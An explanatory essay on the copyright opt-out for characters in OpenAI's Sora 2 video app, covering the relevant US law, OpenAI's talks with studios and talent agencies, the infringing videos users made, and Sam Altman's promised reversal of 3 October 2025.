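# The copyright opt-out in OpenAI's Sora 2 and its reversal

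## Copyright in characters and OpenAI's record before Sora 2

Sora 2 generates short video clips with sound from a user's written description of a scene. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released it on 30 September 2025 along with a social app for sharing the clips. Shortly before the release, the company had told film studios and talent agencies that Sora 2 could show their copyrighted characters unless they objected. Within a week, users had made videos of SpongeBob SquarePants, Pikachu and Mario, as Jackson (2025) reported in *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*. On 3 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised something close to the opposite rule to rightsholders, the owners of copyright in a work or character.

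Under an opt-out, a system may generate a character until the owner objects, while under an opt-in it must have the owner's agreement first. A large studio can keep its characters off a service under either rule. The choice of rule still matters because many owners will say nothing, and under an opt-out their silence counts as permission. Some have never heard of the service, and others own more characters than they could easily list.

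The default also determines who polices the use of protected material. Under an opt-out, the owner has to find out about each new service and file the objections, and OpenAI would not accept one request for a whole catalogue. TheWrap's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood's Uneasy Alliance With AI* called this a task "that no company is equipped to do". An opt-in instead requires the developer to find the owners and negotiate with them. In the meantime, the developer has to run an output filter, software that refuses a request or withholds a video that seems to contain protected material. Filters miss some material, so owners would still have to monitor the service, but only for mistakes, not for every use.

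### What copyright covers in a character

American copyright protects the expression in a work, not the idea behind it. Anyone may write about a rich man who fights crime in a mask, but DC Comics owns Batman. Courts also protect characters separately from the films or comics in which they appear, if the characters are distinctive enough.

A leading case on copyright in characters is *DC Comics v. Towle*. DC Comics sued Mark Towle for selling replicas of the Batmobile, and in 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, sided with DC, according to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *DC Comics Wins Copyright Protection for Batmobile* (2015). Under the court's test, a character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, stay recognisable from one appearance to the next, and be especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression. Famous film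 characters pass this test easily. A judge applied it in a 2026 ruling against the video generator Hailuo and found that dozens of the studios' characters met it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026).

A video can therefore infringe without reproducing a frame of any film. A video of SpongeBob fleeing a traffic stop still depicts the character, even if no episode has such a scene. Copyright does not generally cover a visual style itself, only the works made in it.

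A copyright owner has the exclusive right to copy the work, adapt it, distribute copies, and perform or display it in public. One generated video can involve several of these acts. The system copies the character, the new scene is arguably an adaptation, and the app's feed shows the video to the public.

Anyone who does one of these things without permission or a legal defence commits direct infringement. When a generator is involved, people can dispute whether that is the user who typed the request or the company whose system rendered it. This makes secondary liability, legal responsibility for infringement that someone else commits, important. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026) describes two kinds: vicarious liability, for a party that profits from infringement it could have stopped, and contributory liability, for a party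 that helps someone else infringe. In March 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability to those who induce infringement or provide a service tailored to it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains.

Fair use, the main defence, permits some uses without the owner's consent. Courts decide each case by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Under the notice and takedown procedure in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an owner reports infringing material, and the service avoids damages for what its users posted by removing it. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* advises that most services will want to keep following the procedure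 even after the 2026 ruling. The procedure resembles an opt-out, but Congress designed it for users' uploads, well before a service could make the video itself.

### Training, outputs and likeness

Press reports on Sora 2 often conflate three questions that the law treats separately. Two concern copyright: whether a company may copy films and drawings to train a model, and whether the videos the model generates may show a protected character. The third, whether a video may show a real person's likeness (a recognisable face, body or voice), is not a copyright question.

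*OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (Barkin, 2025) gives two early examples that show the difference. In the first, a user put Ronald McDonald into an episode of the dating show *Love Is Blind*, which raises the issue of protected material in an output. In the second, a user could record a cameo, Sora's feature for capturing one's own likeness and deciding who may use it, and ask for a video of themselves ice-skating on the moon, which involves nobody's character. Neither example settles whether OpenAI was entitled to train on whatever footage the model learned from to draw clowns and skaters.

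A model's training may infringe copyright even if its outputs do not. A developer could train on films without permission and then filter the outputs so well that no character ever appears. Keeping a character out of Sora 2's videos also removes nothing from the model's training. OpenAI told the British government in 2025 that a model cannot currently be made to "forget" what it has learned from a work.

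But outputs do affect the fair use argument for training. In May 2025 the US Copyright Office published a draft report on the subject, which Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases "Pre-Publication Version" of Report on Copyright Issues* summarises. Courts are more likely to find fair use when a use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose. The Office did not consider it transformative to train on a popular animated series in order to generate that series' characters. It added that effective limits on outputs can make the training more transformative. Jenner & Block represents Disney and Universal in a suit on this point, so its emphasis is unsurprising, but the Office's reasoning gives any developer a motive to filter outputs.

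In a statement to a US Senate forum, the Motion Picture Association (2023) called the use of people's likenesses a "non-copyright issue" and accepted that a narrow new law might be appropriate. OpenAI took the same view and supported the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorised digital replicas of people.

### Who the parties are

The Motion Picture Association (MPA) is the trade body of the major US film studios and streaming services. In 2023 its members were Disney, Netflix, Paramount, Sony, Universal and Warner Bros., and Amazon joined in 2024. These companies own many of the best-known characters on screen.

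The three big talent agencies, WME (William Morris Endeavor), CAA (Creative Artists Agency) and UTA (United Talent Agency), mostly do not own copyrights in characters. They negotiate on behalf of actors, writers and directors, and actors usually stand to lose control of their face or voice to a video generator. The same goes for members of SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen actors and other performers. After its 2023 strike, the union won rights to informed consent and payment for digital replicas, but that contract was with the studios and did not bind OpenAI.

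### OpenAI's approaches to the studios

OpenAI unveiled the first Sora in February 2024 and took it to Hollywood the next month. It met the talent agencies first, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI to Meet With Hollywood Studios and Talent Agencies on Sora Integration*, while Altman attended parties during Oscars week. Altman and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then showed the system to executives from Paramount, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery, among others. The Financial Times' *OpenAI courts Hollywood over plans for video generation model Sora* described the meetings as partly an effort to ease fears for the industry. The filmmaker Tyler Perry had just called off an $800 million studio expansion and blamed Sora. An OpenAI spokesperson spoke of "working in collaboration with industry" and of releasing the technology in phases.

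A year of this produced no studio partnership for Sora. Steinberg (2025) wrote in *OpenAI can't afford to ignore Hollywood's warning* that OpenAI executives went back to Los Angeles in February 2025 and left without a deal. Steinberg, a former film and television executive, was writing a critical opinion column, but took the studios' reasons from Bloomberg's reporting. The studios worried about what OpenAI would do with their data and about a backlash from unions so soon after the strikes. Neither reason concerns characters appearing in other people's videos. The studios were deciding whether to become partners, and they could decline.

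Other AI companies had reached agreements with rightsholders. Lionsgate had arranged for the startup Runway to build a model on the studio's catalogue, which left the studio in control of the material. Steinberg urged OpenAI to share revenue with rightsholders in some form, six months before Altman offered to do so.

### The Studio Ghibli images

In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and within a day users were turning family photographs into images in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. OpenAI said in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) that the generator would refuse requests for the style of a living artist, but it told the news site Axios that it permitted "broader studio styles". That distinction is hard to draw for Ghibli, because the studio's look owes so much to its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, who was alive and working.

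ChatGPT's image generator also allowed requests for characters. Axios' *ChatGPT's new image generator blurs copyright lines* (2025) describes it making Muppets, Lego figures and a Pokémon card of the reporter's family cat. ChatGPT refused one request to redraw a photograph in the style of *The Simpsons*, saying the show was copyrighted and trademarked, but complied with the others. Most of its refusals, for any reason, came when the picture was nearly finished, which suggested that much of the checking happened at the end.

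That fits OpenAI's own account of the system, in which the chat model could decline a request, a classifier could block the prompt, and a further monitor could withhold the finished image. So OpenAI was able to filter outputs half a year before Sora 2, whatever it chose to filter. It had also tested these layers using outside testers' attempts to break the rules. Adding the chat model's refusals to the other two layers raised the system's safety score from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered its score for not refusing acceptable requests from 94.1% to 85.6%. The tests covered OpenAI's content policies in general and didn't measure how reliably a filter would catch Pikachu, but a strict filter for characters would presumably also block more acceptable requests.

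At this point OpenAI chose an opt-out for real people. Its earlier DALL·E image generators had tried to block all public figures, but the new one would depict adult public figures unless they asked to be left out. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, on the blog reservoirsamples, that the company did not want to judge who was important enough to deserve protection, so it let people decide for themselves. By September this had changed, and Sora 2 required consent for a living person's likeness, while the opt-out now applied to characters.

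### What OpenAI told governments about opt-outs

OpenAI lobbied against opt-outs for training while it was running an opt-out for faces. In March 2025 it told the White House that training on copyrighted works was fair use, and that its models "are trained to not replicate works for consumption by the public". It criticised the European Union for letting any rightsholder withhold works from text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis on which training depends.

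OpenAI stated its position most fully in the *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), its response to a British proposal to copy the European scheme. The company argued that if owners could easily reserve their rights, most copyrighted material would disappear from training, and only firms that already had large amounts of data could build advanced models. It said that no machine-readable standard worked at scale, so developers would struggle to tell which works were off limits, and that each new training run would need another legal check. OpenAI also opposed mandatory licensing because it would amount to an opt-in.

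OpenAI asked the British government to regulate outputs instead. It proposed letting developers train freely on lawfully obtained copies if they took "reasonable measures" to prevent infringing outputs. These could include removing duplicate works from the training data, teaching a model to refuse requests for copyrighted material, and blocking infringing outputs as the model produced them. OpenAI warned, however, that strict filters would also block lawful uses, such as a short quotation in a lesson on writing. If a determined user got around a developer's good-faith safeguards, OpenAI wanted the user to be liable.

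On the day Sora 2 came out, Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*, contrasted this campaign with the new opt-out. Jackson also noted that blocking a named character in outputs may well be easier than removing works from training after the fact, which weakens the charge of inconsistency. The opt-out is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's British submission, which asked for freedom in training on the understanding that developers would work to prevent infringing outputs. Under the Sora 2 default, OpenAI would act to prevent them only after the owner objected.

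### The lawsuits of 2025

By then Hollywood had started suing over outputs. On 11 June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, a San Francisco company that sells subscriptions to an image generator, in federal court in Los Angeles. Their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) called the service a "virtual vending machine" for copies of their works and included pictures of Darth Vader, the Minions and others that Midjourney had produced from simple prompts. The studios objected to the training as well as the outputs.

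Much of Disney and Universal's argument against Midjourney was about filters. The studios said they had asked Midjourney to stop, or at least to adopt the protections that other AI services used, and that it had ignored them. They pointed out that Midjourney already screened for violence and nudity, so it could also reject prompts that named their characters and check images before releasing them. OpenAI could answer that, unlike Midjourney, it would block a character on request. But the studios also claimed that they alone may build a business around their characters, and on that view OpenAI would have to ask before using a character, even if it offered to stop later.

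Warner Bros. Discovery filed its own suit against Midjourney on 4 September over Batman, Bugs Bunny, Scooby-Doo and other characters. According to Claims Journal (2025), it alleged that Midjourney had once blocked subscribers from making videos out of many infringing images, but had lifted the block the month before and called the change an "improvement".

On 16 September the three studios jointly sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind Hailuo. They accused it of training on their works, generating their characters on demand and using those characters in advertisements for a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". According to Claims Journal's *Disney, Universal, Warner Bros Discovery Sue MiniMax for Copyright Infringement* (2025), they sought MiniMax's profits from the infringement and an order barring it from offering Hailuo without copyright protections. OpenAI sent out its notice within two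 weeks of this suit, before any court had ruled on the merits of any of these cases.

Anthropic, a rival AI developer, was also in the news that month for agreeing to pay at least $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, had the case in mind when warning in The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app to rival TikTok* (2025) that OpenAI was "certainly opening themselves up to lawsuits in particular cases". The settlement is a limited guide to Sora 2, because Anthropic was paying for having downloaded pirated books. The judge had already held that training on books was fair use, and the authors had not claimed that the outputs of Anthropic's model, Claude, copied their work.

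## The opt-out notice and the first days of Sora 2

The Wall Street Journal first reported the opt-out on Monday 29 September 2025, the day before the release. GigaLaw's *OpenAI's New Video Generator Would Require Copyright Owners to Opt Out* (2025) reprints the opening of the article, which cites unnamed "people familiar with the matter" as saying that OpenAI had begun alerting talent agencies and studios over the previous week.

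Reuters repeated the Journal's report without confirming it. In *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out*, Babu credited the Journal for every detail of the opt-out and noted that OpenAI had not yet answered a request for comment. The article's only other information came from Wired, which had seen documents describing a separate Sora app with a vertical feed, ten-second clips and an identity check.

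The Journal quoted one OpenAI executive on the record, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, who said, "Our general approach has been to treat likeness and copyright distinctly." Music Business Worldwide's *OpenAI’s Sora promises ‘unprecedented realism’ in AI-generated videos* repeats the quote. Kwon's remark explains why there were separate rules for likeness and copyright, but not how either worked. Within days OpenAI confirmed to the Guardian that it would not accept blanket opt-outs, so there is little reason to doubt the Journal's sources on the main points.

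### How an owner could opt out

Studios had about a week's notice. Newcomer's *Hollywood Sees OpenAI Turning its Back on the Movies* describes OpenAI "tersely informing" them the week before the release, partly because the company feared leaks and had barely let most of its own employees try the app. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), dates the internal release to that same week, so the studios heard at roughly the same time as most of OpenAI's staff.

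OpenAI gave some interested parties no notice. One major talent agency heard rumours and had to approach the company, according to *How Sam Altman Played Hollywood*, a Hollywood Reporter investigation (Cho, 2025). Cartoon Brew, which covers the animation business, pointed out that the default would apply to copyright owners whether or not they knew about it. An independent animator might well have had no agency or studio to tell them.

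Owners who did hear in time had to opt out item by item. *Hollywood-AI battle heats up, as OpenAI and studios clash over copyrights*, by Lee and Masunaga in the Los Angeles Times, reports that OpenAI told studios to declare which pieces of intellectual property they were withdrawing. There would be no "blanket opt-out across all of an artist or studio's work", according to the Journal, quoted in Dark Horizons' *Sora Videos Spark Copyright Limits Talk*.

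Owners made their requests through an online form, which Barkin says they could use to ask OpenAI to block a specific character or to flag a particular video. If OpenAI blocks a character, the system should refuse later requests for it, which is what an opt-out normally means. Flagging a video is closer to notice and takedown, because a user has already made the clip and other people may have watched and saved it. Jackson understood the Journal to mean that owners would have to report violations they discovered. The Guardian's *OpenAI Promises More 'Granular Control' to Copyright Owners* reports that OpenAI called the form a "copyright disputes form".

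One agency executive told the Hollywood Reporter that the link OpenAI supplied "acts more like a mechanism for reporting infractions", and several sources said there was no formal way to opt out. The A.V. Club's *Hollywood agents say Sam Altman double-crossed them*, which summarises these interviews, adds that the process was slow and that OpenAI had nobody dedicated to copyright safeguards at launch, though it later assigned a few people. If the executive was right, owners had no dependable way to object before the first infringing video appeared, and OpenAI was offering little more than the takedown procedure that American services already follow.

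Some executives also worried that using the process, or even discussing it, would commit them to policing Sora from then on. Rob Rosenberg, a lawyer and former Showtime executive, called the arrangement a "false bargain" in which an owner who failed to opt out would take the blame.

### Disney and WME

Disney seems to have had some success in keeping its characters out of Sora. Less than a day after the release, users reported that Sora would not generate videos of Darth Vader and Mickey Mouse. Gizmodo (2025) connected this with a Reuters report that Disney had opted out. The connection is plausible, but OpenAI could also have blocked the two characters on its own initiative, since Disney was already suing Midjourney over images of Darth Vader and other characters.

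Sora still generated material from other Disney properties. 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Copyright Infringement Machine Features Nazi SpongeBobs and Criminal Pikachus* describes a "pixel-perfect" scene from a nonexistent episode of *The Simpsons*, as well as a fake *Star Wars*. The A.V. Club lists *Gravity Falls*, another Disney series, among the shows whose characters Sora produced. OpenAI may have blocked individual characters instead of whole catalogues, or its filter may simply have missed a lot. In a letter quoted by TheWrap, Disney told OpenAI to exclude all of its works and denied that it needed to "opt out" to keep its rights.

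The talent agency WME notified OpenAI that it was withdrawing all of its clients. This blanket request also concerned people's likenesses, so it does not show that OpenAI made an exception to its rule on characters. Under the rules OpenAI published on 30 September, Sora was not supposed to depict living people without their consent, so the request should have been unnecessary. However, WME had reason to be cautious, because OpenAI had first told it something different.

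### What OpenAI told the agencies

The fullest account of the talks comes from an unnamed agency executive, who told Cho that OpenAI had been "purposely misleading". The OpenAI team included Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer; Rohan Sahai, who led the Sora product; Varun Shetty, the vice president for media partnerships; and Anna McKean, who led talent partnerships. The executive said the team was upbeat and repeatedly described an opt-in that would protect the likenesses and intellectual property of the agency's clients.

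When the agencies compared notes, they found that OpenAI had told some executives it would require an opt-in for both likenesses and intellectual property. It had told others the opposite, or had not mentioned that it would treat the two differently. The A.V. Club attributes these conflicting statements to Altman personally, but Cho attributes them to OpenAI's team. Keegan's *Hollywood talent agencies were blindsided by OpenAI’s Sora* also says that "OpenAI executives" told agencies their clients would have to opt out one by one.

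Lee and Masunaga cite two people, again unnamed, who said that Sora 2 would include actors unless they opted out. OpenAI disputes this and says it always intended to give actors and other public figures control over the use of their likeness.

The Journal was already reporting on 29 September that Sora would not generate recognisable public figures without their permission, which supports OpenAI's account of the rule at launch. The article doesn't settle what OpenAI's staff had said the week before. WME reportedly heard first that its clients would have to opt out individually, and later that OpenAI would not use their likenesses without permission. So OpenAI apparently changed either the rule or its explanation of it during the talks. The agency executive saw deliberate deception, but a team explaining an unfinished policy in a hurry could have caused the same confusion.

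OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, later described a "thoughtful, deliberative process" of consulting rightsholders before and after the release, in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025). A week seems too short for much consultation, particularly with an agency that had to make the first call.

### The rule for real people

OpenAI's published rule for likenesses was opt-in, with detailed controls. To appear in videos, a user first recorded a cameo by reading out three numbers and then looking left, right, up and down, according to 404 Media. The recording also confirmed the user's identity. The user then decided who could put them in a video: nobody else, selected friends, mutual friends or everyone, which was the setting Altman chose.

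People could also revoke permission. They could see every video that contained their cameo, including other users' unpublished drafts, and delete any of them. They could set conditions on how they appeared. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) gives the example of a person who asks to always wear a fedora.

"If you haven't uploaded a cameo, your likeness can't be used," OpenAI wrote in a release quoted in *OpenAI made a TikTok for deepfakes*. The company said in its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the model's safety documentation, that it blocked written requests for public figures and any video of a real person who had not consented. It also turned off video uploads and restricted photographs of people.

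This did not keep out dead celebrities, or reliably keep out living ones. 404 Media saw Michael Jackson dancing in the feed, and Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* reports that a request for a woman who looked like Monroe produced Monroe riding a dragon. Lee and Masunaga describe a clip of Jackson taking a selfie with Bryan Cranston, the living star of *Breaking Bad*.

Live-action roles are a problem for Kwon's distinction. SpongeBob has no actor's face, but a video of Cranston's character as viewers know him would also show Cranston. If the studio had not opted out and the actor had not opted in, the copyright default would allow the video and the likeness default would block it.

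The system card has no section on copyrighted characters, and OpenAI published no figure for how often its safeguards blocked them. OpenAI had outside testers try to produce nudity, extremism, violence and misused likenesses, among other things, and published how often the safeguards stopped them. For sexual content involving a likeness, the figure was 98.4%.

Sora, like ChatGPT's image generator, already had filters that OpenAI could have applied to characters. Sora's filters examined the prompt, the frames of the finished video and a transcript of the sound. For music, the company did not wait for objections, and said that it blocked attempts to imitate living artists or existing works. According to Jackson, it also carried over the image generator's block on the styles of living artists. Nobody knows how well a similar default block on characters would have worked at launch, but OpenAI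 chose not to have one. Shetty told Newcomer that this choice allowed users freedom of creative expression, and that OpenAI had to keep up with other companies that were doing the same.

### The first videos

Reporters who opened the app that week found familiar characters almost immediately. 404 Media saw Pikachu stealing Poké Balls from a pharmacy, SpongeBob dressed as Hitler giving a speech about fish, and Rick and Morty, from the adult cartoon of that name, inside several video games. The Guardian reviewed the feed separately and found SpongeBob and characters from *Pokémon*, *Rick and Morty* and *South Park*.

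Many of these were jokes that no studio would have made, but others were closer to the original shows. Matt Belloni, a journalist at Puck, asked for a clip of Cartman from *South Park* delivering the courtroom speech from *A Few Good Men*. Dark Horizons reported that the result copied the show's animation and voices fairly convincingly. Scientific American reports that people were joining *South Park* clips into whole episodes and posting them elsewhere. A homemade episode is probably harder to defend as fair use than a clip of Pikachu shoplifting, because courts consider the effect on the original's market.

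Sora 2 sometimes produced material resembling works that users had not named. One user asked for a young woman riding a dragon through a world of flowers in the style of Studio Ghibli, and received what Gizmodo recognised as an anime version of *The NeverEnding Story*. A filter that checked prompts only for titles and names would have allowed that request. The clip suggests that the training data included the film or images from it.

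Nobody seems to have counted such videos, so it is uncertain how common they were. Gizmodo thought that copyrighted material dominated most users' imaginations, and 404 Media called it the app's apparent main use. *From Video Clips to Creation Trajectory* (2026) presents a later dataset of Sora videos sorted by main theme, such as animals, vehicles or food. Those labels don't separate out copyrighted material. The animal category includes anthropomorphic animals, so it would presumably contain both Sonic the Hedgehog and people's pets.

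The evidence is therefore journalists' impressions, which probably overstate the share of character videos. Reporters deliberately test a new tool's limits, as 404 Media acknowledged, and the clips that spread to other platforms were the most striking ones. Sora also mainly showed users videos from people they followed or interacted with, so no reporter saw a representative sample. Another popular genre used no studio's characters. One such video showed Altman shoplifting computer chips from Target, and the user who posted it claimed it was the most-liked video on the app. Still, several outlets independently named the same few series within days, which would be unlikely if character videos were rare.

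### Were Japanese characters less protected?

Gamereactor's *Sam Altman reveals "more granular control" for IP owners* claimed, without evidence, that Sora 2 protected Western properties from the start while Japanese ones such as *Pokémon* and *Dragon Ball* were "fair game". Reports from the first days suggest a different pattern.

| Character or series | Owner | Country | Reported result | Source |
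|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darth Vader, Mickey Mouse | Disney | US | Refused | Gizmodo |
| *The Simpsons* | Disney | US | Generated | 404 Media |
| SpongeBob, *South Park* | Paramount | US | Generated | The Guardian |
| *Rick and Morty* | Warner Bros. Discovery | US | Generated | Scientific American |
| Pikachu, Mario | Nintendo and partners | Japan | Generated | 404 Media |
| Sonic, Solid Snake | Sega, Konami | Japan | Generated | Gizmodo |

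Gamereactor was right that Japanese characters were available, but most of the American ones were too. The only refusals in these reports involve Disney, which had reportedly opted out, so whether an owner had objected explains the refusals better than the owner's nationality.

A weaker version of the claim could still be true. The Journal described notices to talent agencies and studios, and Japanese game publishers may have heard later or not at all, which would have left them less time to object. To test for a difference in the filter itself, someone would have had to try equally famous American and Japanese characters with the same prompts on the same day, before OpenAI tightened the rules, and no one seems to have done so.

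### The app's early popularity

At the time, Sora was available only by invitation and only on iPhones in the United States and Canada. The firm Appfigures estimated that the app was downloaded 56,000 times on its first day and 164,000 times over its first two, according to Appetizer Mobile's *OpenAI Sora soars to 1 in App Store* (2025). In November, Appfigures raised its first-day estimate to 110,000, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Sora Tops Apple App Store Charts*.

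Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, said on 9 October that the app had passed a million downloads in under five days. BGR's *Sora Reaches 1M Downloads On iPhone Faster Than ChatGPT* (2025) compares this with tracking data that showed only 627,000 in the first week. OpenAI had access to the actual count, and Appfigures' later correction suggests that the early estimates were too low. Downloads overstate use, because anyone could install the app but needed an invitation to use it.

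It is unclear how much of this demand was due to the characters. OpenAI said its testers thought cameos were what made the app different and fun. The agency executive who spoke to the Hollywood Reporter believed OpenAI knew exactly what it was doing when it released Sora without protections. Ed Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, accused the company of orchestrating the launch for publicity, but Chang told Bloomberg Law that the release was "absolutely not a press stunt".

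On Friday 3 October, Sora reached first place on Apple's US App Store, ahead of Google's Gemini and OpenAI's own ChatGPT. Newcomer published Shetty's defence of the opt-out that day, and a few hours later Altman announced that the policy would change.

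## The promise of 3 October 2025 and the industry's objections

In *Sora update #1*, Altman promised two changes "soon". Rightsholders would get "more granular control over generation of characters", in a form "similar to the opt-in model for likeness" but with additional controls. OpenAI would also try sharing revenue with rightsholders who wanted users to generate their characters. The post gave no specific date for either change, and no rate or method for the payments.

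Altman published the promise on his blog on Friday 3 October. Music Business Worldwide and The Guardian date it to Saturday, probably because it was already Saturday in Britain when the post went up.

### Did Altman promise an opt-in?

Taken literally, the comparison with likeness means that OpenAI would block characters by default. People who had not recorded a cameo were not supposed to appear in videos, so a similar rule would keep SpongeBob out until Paramount agreed. The revenue plan also suggests a default block, since it covers only rightsholders who "want their characters generated by users".

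Other parts of the post are compatible with an opt-out. Altman wrote that owners wanted to specify how a character could appear, "including not at all", and that OpenAI would let them decide. An owner who has to select "not at all" is opting out. The post doesn't mention owners who never respond.

Journalists disagreed about what Altman's post meant. Bloomberg Law reported a switch to an "opt-in" framework, and Newcomer reported a move towards one. A Reuters story in The Sunday Guardian said only that owners would be able to block their characters, and the headline on Jackson's article still described an opt-out. The Guardian's report on the post quoted OpenAI's Varun Shetty as saying the company would work with rightsholders to block characters "at their request". That also describes an opt-out, although Shetty may have said it before Altman wrote the post.

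Around the time of the post, users noticed that Sora had begun refusing prompts for *South Park*, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI suddenly remembers that copyright law exists*. OpenAI later told Lee and Masunaga that it had guardrails against well-known characters. Blocking famous characters by default gives Paramount roughly what an opt-in would, but it doesn't protect an independent animator whose work OpenAI has never heard of. The post is best read as a statement that OpenAI meant to move towards an opt-in. Its wording still allowed the company to keep generating characters whose lesser-known owners had said nothing.

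The offer to share revenue was even vaguer, because there was little revenue to share. Altman wrote that OpenAI would "have to somehow make money for video generation", as people were making far more videos than expected, often for tiny audiences. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he said that no advertising model could cover the cost of memes sent to three friends, so some users would have to pay. OpenAI would then need a way to divide the money when, for example, SpongeBob and Pikachu appeared in the same clip. Dan Neely, whose company Vermillio protects characters and likenesses for studios and performers, told Lee and Masunaga that a single scheme would not suit everyone.

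OpenAI had made a similar promise in May 2024, when it announced Media Manager, a tool that would let artists keep their work out of training. The Decoder pointed out that the company had still not released it. Media Manager concerned training, not outputs, but the delay is a reason to doubt that OpenAI would act "soon".

### The objections in order

Most of Hollywood's public objections came after Altman's promise. The main exception was WME, which told its agents in a memo around 1 October, the day after the release, that it had opted out all of its clients. No Film School's *Hollywood Fights Back Against Sora 2* quotes a longer version of the memo, which says the decision applied "regardless of whether IP rights holders have opted out". If a studio left a live-action character available, the actor who played the part would therefore still be opted out. WME wanted control for its own clients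 and did not propose a general rule for characters.

On Monday 6 October, the Motion Picture Association (MPA) responded for the studios in *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025). Its chairman, Charles Rivkin, acknowledged that OpenAI would "soon" offer more control but called for "immediate and decisive action". He said that preventing infringement remained OpenAI's responsibility, not the rightsholders'. On that view, controls that owners must set themselves are not enough, and OpenAI must keep infringing videos off the service whether or not an owner has used them. The statement did not mention payment.

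CAA's statement called "control, permission for use and compensation" a fundamental right of the people who make creative work, and asked whether OpenAI believed it could "just steal" that work. The agency also said it was open to hearing OpenAI's solutions. TheWrap's *CAA Takes Hard Line Against OpenAI's Sora* dates the statement to Wednesday 8 October. Newsio's *Top Hollywood agencies slam OpenAI's Sora as exploitation* (2025), a copy of a CNBC report, gives Thursday, but Wednesday is probably right because TheWrap repeated it in a later story.

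UTA had joined the objections by the end of the week. MPR News (2025) quotes the agency's promise to "fight tirelessly" for its clients, and Lee and Masunaga report that it, too, claimed a right to control and payment on the clients' behalf.

On Thursday 9 October, six days after Altman's post, SAG-AFTRA's leaders, Sean Astin and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, sent the union's members a memo that still described the opt-out as OpenAI's policy. "Opt-out isn't consent", they wrote in the memo, which TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's Sean Astin Condemns Sora 2's 'Opt-Out' Copyright Model* quotes at length. They wanted an opt-in for creative work as well as for a performer's image, likeness or voice, and they gave OpenAI credit for the cameo feature.

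Lee and Masunaga, in an article in print by 13 October, quote a statement from Warner Bros. Discovery without giving its date. The company said that content owners "do not need to 'opt out' to prevent infringing uses", much as Disney had told OpenAI in its letter. It gave its view of the law but made no specific request. A person familiar with the company told TheWrap that it had privately alerted OpenAI to *Rick and Morty* characters getting past the guardrails.

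The MPA, CAA and SAG-AFTRA issued their statements after Altman had announced the reversal, so the statements cannot have caused it, though they do suggest how little his promise satisfied the industry. If outside pressure did cause the reversal, most of that pressure was private or came from the press. WME and reportedly Disney had opted out, and the agencies had been arguing with OpenAI since before the launch. According to Newcomer, Shetty's defence of the opt-out "caused a bit of a stir" shortly before the reversal. The Decoder inferred from the speed of the reversal that copyright holders had responded forcefully. That is plausible, though still an inference, and a letter from a studio's lawyers may well have influenced OpenAI more than a press release.

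### Surprise or calculation?

Altman explained the change to reporters on 6 October at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference. *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama* (Field, 2025) reports that he said the change came from talking to stakeholders, and that video "felt more different to images than people expected". OpenAI had also thought it could slow the app's growth, but had failed. Altman told Stratechery that rightsholders wanted more restrictions on videos than on images because videos feel more lifelike and have a stronger emotional effect.

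Disney and Universal had already sued Midjourney over still images in June, so video cannot explain why owners objected at all, though it may well have made them angrier.

Altman also said that many owners wanted their characters to appear more often. In *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, an interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he described rightsholders who worried that "you won't put my character in enough", a remark quoted in Tangermann's *Sam Altman Says Copyright Holders Are Begging for Their Characters*. He told Stratechery that within a year or so owners would be calling OpenAI unfair for leaving them out. He said that more owners had approached him in favour than against, but admitted that this was "a biased sample". It probably was, because an owner who wants exposure has a reason to call OpenAI's chief executive, while one who is considering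 a lawsuit will leave the matter to lawyers.

Shetty similarly told Lee and Masunaga that users' excitement about their favourite characters was an opportunity for rightsholders to connect with fans. Neither executive named a rightsholder who felt this way. Even if many did, that would not justify an opt-out, since a rightsholder who wants their characters to appear in more videos can opt in.

The agencies thought OpenAI had planned the whole thing. The A.V. Club reports that the unnamed executive in Cho's investigation called the launch "a very calculated set of moves". Tangermann's *It Sounds Like OpenAI Really, Really Messed Up With Hollywood* quotes a WME partner who asked OpenAI's staff how they could expect a partnership after they had "set the bridge on fire".

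*Furor over Sora "opt out" for copyright owners* (2025), posted on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World on the day of the reversal, described a pattern in OpenAI's launches. In May 2024, Altman tweeted "Her" as ChatGPT gained a voice resembling that of Scarlett Johansson, the star of the film *Her*. When OpenAI released its new image generator in 2025, he changed his profile picture to one in the style of Studio Ghibli. Both launches caused an uproar and brought OpenAI extensive coverage.

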